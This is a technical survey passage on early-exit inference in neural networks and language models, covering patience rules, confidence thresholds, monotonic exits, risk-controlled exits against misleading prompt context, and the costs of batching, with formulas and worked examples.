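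*BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the patience rule for language models that classify text. On a paraphrase task, the 12-layer model ALBERT made more errors after layer 10, even though its confidence, measured by entropy, kept rising. With t = 6, patience raised ALBERT's average score on eight language tasks from 84.4 to 85.1 and made it 1.57 times as fast. The rule cannot stop before layer 7 at this setting, which limits the speedup to about 1.7 times. On BERT, a similar model, patience lowered accuracy on one inference task from 84.5% to 83.6%.

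Zhou and colleagues also proved that, with two classes, patience raises accuracy if

n − t < (1/2q)^t · (p/q) − p,

where n is the number of internal classifiers, q is their error rate and p is the final classifier's error rate. For n = 12, q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, this requires t ≥ 4. Rearranging the condition gives a factor of q^(t+1), the probability that t + 1 classifiers are all wrong if their errors are independent. In practice, neighbouring readouts often share errors. This helps to explain why stopping at a repeated prediction more than halved ResNet-50's accuracy in *When Do Models Actually Decide?*, where the probes were also much weaker than Zhou and colleagues' jointly trained classifiers.

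In 2022, Schuster and colleagues brought early exit to text generation with CALM (Confident Adaptive Language Modeling), which can stop at a different layer for each token. One version stops when the gap between the two highest probabilities is large enough. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* later introduced a rule that uses the order in which the top-ranked tokens stop changing from layer to layer.

### Do newer models leave less room?

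*Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to train exits: together with the whole network, one stage at a time, or on top of a finished network. Only the last keeps the network's weights fixed, so its final layer makes the same predictions as before.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, read the intermediate layers of frozen language models with the logit lens and stopped when the logits were similar enough to the final ones. A real system couldn't do this, because it would need the final logits before deciding whether to stop. The table shows the largest share of layers the models could skip while losing at most about five points of accuracy.

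| Model | Year | Skipped on MMLU | Skipped on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2024 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models leave less room for early exit. The drop in scores from Llama 2 to its successors supports this, but GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models, leaves the most room. Each score is also based on only 100 questions. Two of their other results suggest that training moves decisions to later layers. Pythia-12B's middle layers became less similar to its output as training progressed, and the logits of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B approached their final values at later layers than those of the base version.

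These percentages are not an upper limit for a classifier, because it needs only the right top answer, not similar logits for the whole vocabulary. *River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) gives a very different estimate for Llama 3.2 1B, using pretrained exit layers. If each token exited at the first layer that gave its final prediction, the model could in theory run 3.3 times as fast, with a 6% drop in accuracy. But the prediction may change after that layer and then return, so the estimate can overstate how early answers settle.

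Extra training doesn't guarantee that a model can exit early without scoring worse. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tested LayerSkip models, versions of Llama whose extra training improves their intermediate predictions. Exiting early lowered these models' scores by up to 33 points on school mathematics, but not at all on news summaries.

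One reason is that early layers can be confident and wrong. *SpecBound* (2026) addresses this by raising the softmax temperature in early layers. At layer ℓ of L, it is

T = 1 + α(1 − ℓ/L).

For α = 1, the temperature at a quarter of the depth is 1.75. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 would then give a top probability of 0.78 instead of 0.94, so a threshold of 0.9 would no longer stop the network there. The correction lowers confidence in all early answers, including correct ones.

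### Making each input improve with depth

Some systems have to stop when time runs out, regardless of the readings. In these systems, more computation should never make an answer worse. *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *conditional monotonicity* for this property when it holds for every input, not just on average.

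In MSDNet, an image network trained with exits, later exits did not always give better answers for individual images. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose at every exit, but about 30% of test images were classified correctly at one exit and incorrectly at a later one. Some of these became correct again, so not all were late reversals. For one image, the probability the network gave the true class was about 75% at the second exit, near zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and near zero at the last.

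The remedy starts with a strict rule: a class remains a candidate only if its logit has been above a threshold at every exit so far. The candidates share the probability equally. If cat is one of ten candidates at the first exit and one of four at the second, its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25. It can fall only if cat is eliminated. An eliminated class can never return, so one weak early exit can prevent a late correction. The strict rule also lowered accuracy considerably, because the network has to choose arbitrarily among the remaining candidates.

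The practical version keeps the sizes of the positive logits. At exit m of M, the score of class y is

Π max(fᵢ(y), 0)^(i/M), for i = 1 to m,

where fᵢ(y) is the logit at exit i. Dividing each score by the sum over all classes gives the probabilities. Suppose a network has two exits, with logits for cat, dog and fox of 4, 1 and −1 at the first and 1, 4 and 2 at the second. With softmax, the probability of cat falls from 0.95 to 0.04. With the product it falls from 0.67 to 0.33, so the answer still changes to dog, but less drastically.

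Jazbec and colleagues applied this formula to trained networks without retraining them. On CIFAR-100, the share of images classified correctly at one exit and wrongly at a later one fell from about 30% to 13%. If all the prevented reversals had otherwise lasted to the final exit, final accuracy would have risen by about 17 points. But the researchers describe average accuracy as largely preserved, with some improvement on this dataset. Most of the prevented reversals were therefore probably temporary, or preventing them also eliminated some early right answers or late corrections. On ImageNet, the probability of the true class never fell by more than 0.01 between exits, but the answer can still become wrong if another class overtakes it.

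The method makes early probabilities too low, which matters if an exit rule relies on them. Fine-tuning the network on the product mostly fixed this but lost some accuracy and monotonicity. The method also works less well with few classes, and Jazbec and colleagues recommend returning the most confident answer so far when there are fewer than five.

### A threshold that limits the risk of harm

In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2026, first appeared October 2025), Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues use early exit to guard against misleading text in a prompt. False demonstrations do some of their damage in late layers, so stopping earlier may prevent that damage.

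The rule runs the model with the supplied context and stops at the first layer where the highest probability reaches a threshold λ. For classification, it can stop only in the second half of the layers, because the models were often confidently wrong in the first half. If no layer reaches λ, the system discards the context and returns the full model's answer to the question alone.

The loss for each question compares this system's answer with the full model's answer without the context. It is +1 if the context turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. The *risk* is the average loss. If the context makes 8 out of 100 answers wrong and corrects 5, the measured risk is 0.03.

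To choose λ, one first sets a maximum risk ε and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. A method called Learn then Test measures the loss of each candidate λ on labelled calibration examples. It accepts a candidate only if the data give strong enough evidence that its true risk is at most ε, allowing for the number of candidates tested. The method works even when risk does not rise or fall consistently with λ, as happened in these experiments.

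The test needs losses between 0 and 1. CALM handled negative losses by replacing them with zero. In the example, this would raise the measured risk from 0.03 to 0.08 and rule out a λ that meets a limit of 0.05. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale both the loss and the limit:

loss′ = (loss + 1)/2 and ε′ = (ε + 1)/2.

The measured risk becomes 0.515 and the limit 0.525, so the benefits of good context still count.

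The measured risk also has to be below the limit by a safety margin. With the Hoeffding bound, a simpler and looser bound than the one in the study, the margin for a single candidate on the original scale is

2√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of calibration examples. For δ = 0.05, it is about 0.077 with 1,000 examples and 0.024 with 10,000. With only 1,000 examples and ε = 0.05, this simpler test would accept a λ only if the context helped on balance. A threshold that no layer can reach is always safe, because the system then ignores every context and the risk is exactly zero.

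The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on new inputs is at most ε. It assumes that the calibration examples and new inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. It doesn't protect individual users or guarantee a low risk on misleading contexts alone. If 90% of contexts have an average loss of −0.05 and the other 10% have an average loss of 0.5, the overall risk is

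0.9 × (−0.05) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005,

well below a limit of 0.05, even though the bad contexts do great harm. Wynn and colleagues did find cases where the risk on false demonstrations alone exceeded the limit.

The experiments covered eight classification tasks and four Llama models, two of them LayerSkip versions. Arbitrary words such as "river" and "stone" replaced the original labels, because the models had memorised many of the datasets. The average risk stayed below the limit for every model and task, including when the share of false demonstrations varied from 5% to 90% in both the calibration and test data.

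With false demonstrations, early exit was more accurate than the full model on most datasets for a wide range of thresholds λ. On some tasks, some of these thresholds also kept at least 95% of the accuracy gained from correct demonstrations, but on others no threshold achieved both.

At ε = 0.05, the system ran 53% fewer layers on average with the rescaled loss than with negative losses replaced by zero. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions, it ran up to 81.8% fewer. These savings are relative to the older way of choosing λ, not to the full model. For classification, the system always runs at least half the layers, and discarding the context requires another full pass.

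On SQuAD 2.0, the system discarded only 3.0% of misleading passages and 0.9% of useful ones. When it discarded a misleading passage, the answer without the passage was better than the early-exit answer on 71% of questions.

The savings also depend on which kind of error is limited. In one set of tests in *Fast yet Safe* (2024), a risk limit of 0.01 let the model exit 59% to 64% earlier on average when the loss measured errors in the predicted regions of an image, but at most 3.5% earlier when it measured errors in the probabilities. This fits the late improvement in TabPFN-3's probabilities.

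### Why skipped layers save less time than expected

Readouts take time too. A small classifier on an image network may add little time, but a language model's output layer covers the whole vocabulary. Liu and colleagues report that one such readout uses 6.5% of the model's weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Reading all 31 intermediate layers this way would use about twice as many weights as the model itself. A classifier can avoid most of this work by computing only the logits of the permitted answers, and most systems check only a few layers.

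Stopping early creates another problem in text generation. At each layer, attention uses stored results from earlier tokens, called *keys* and *values*. If one token stops at layer 10 and a later token continues to layer 20, the first token's keys and values are missing from layers 11 to 20. The system can run the missing layers for the first token, exclude that token from attention in those layers, or calculate approximate keys and values from its last state, as CALM does. It can also prevent later tokens from going deeper than earlier ones. Shen and Zou found that each method lost either time or accuracy. A classifier that returns a single answer avoids this problem because no later token needs the missing results.

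In generated text, an error in one token also affects every later token. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) took every token from layer 12 of a 24-layer model. The text typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens, and perplexity rose from 1.70 to 178. Running the full model for low-confidence tokens gave a perplexity of 3.2 with half the full model's computation. Running it at fixed intervals, with the same amount of computation, gave 14.4, so confidence helped identify the tokens that needed more layers.

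Shen and Zou's system fills in the missing keys and values by running copies of the remaining layers compressed to 4-bit weights. With this system, Llama-3.1-8B used only about three full-precision layers on MMLU, and its accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.1%. The other layers still ran in compressed form, so this doesn't mean that the model's answers had settled by layer 3. On school mathematics, the system was 1.78 times as fast as the original model, compared with 1.88 times when all the layers were compressed, so most of the speedup probably came from compression.

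The largest obstacle on a busy server is *batching*, which means processing many requests together. Teerapittayanon and colleagues already noted that a batch has to wait for its slowest input, and *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022) observes that the full speedup often requires processing one input at a time. For a single request, if a share p of tokens exits after a share r of the layers, the ideal speedup is

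1 / (1 − p(1 − r)).

With p = 0.9 and r = 0.25, this is 3.1. But if 47 requests run together and exit independently, they all exit early in only 0.9⁴⁷, or 0.7%, of steps. In nearly all the remaining steps, the processor still has to load the weights of the late layers. Loading weights often takes most of the time, so computing those layers for fewer requests saves little. On Llama-2-70B, this approach gained at most 7%.

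Making the whole batch exit together saves more computation but can make the answers much worse. Liu and colleagues compared several exit rules on a 40-layer LayerSkip model with an exit after layer 15, using batches of 64 requests.

| Rule | Tokens exiting, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, mixed reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 0% | 26.4% | 46.8% |
| Each request runs alone | 50.7% | 21.6% | 43.0% |
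| Exit if all tokens meet the threshold | 0.5% | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Exit if most tokens meet it | 83.5% | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| DREX | 53% | 20.8% | 44.0% |

Under the majority rule, 17% of tokens in the mathematics test exited without meeting the threshold, and accuracy fell sharply. The output at layer 15 was evidently not good enough for those tokens.

DREX avoids these forced exits. It holds tokens that need the late layers until several can go through together, so it loads those layers' weights less often. It made LayerSkip models 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast at summarising news, with a loss of at most 1.4 points on a standard measure of summary quality. It made Llama-2-70B about 2.2 times as fast when 90% of tokens exited a quarter of the way through the layers. Liu and colleagues assigned those exits at random, so the speedup is evidence that the scheduling works but doesn't show whether the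 model's predictions had settled by that layer.
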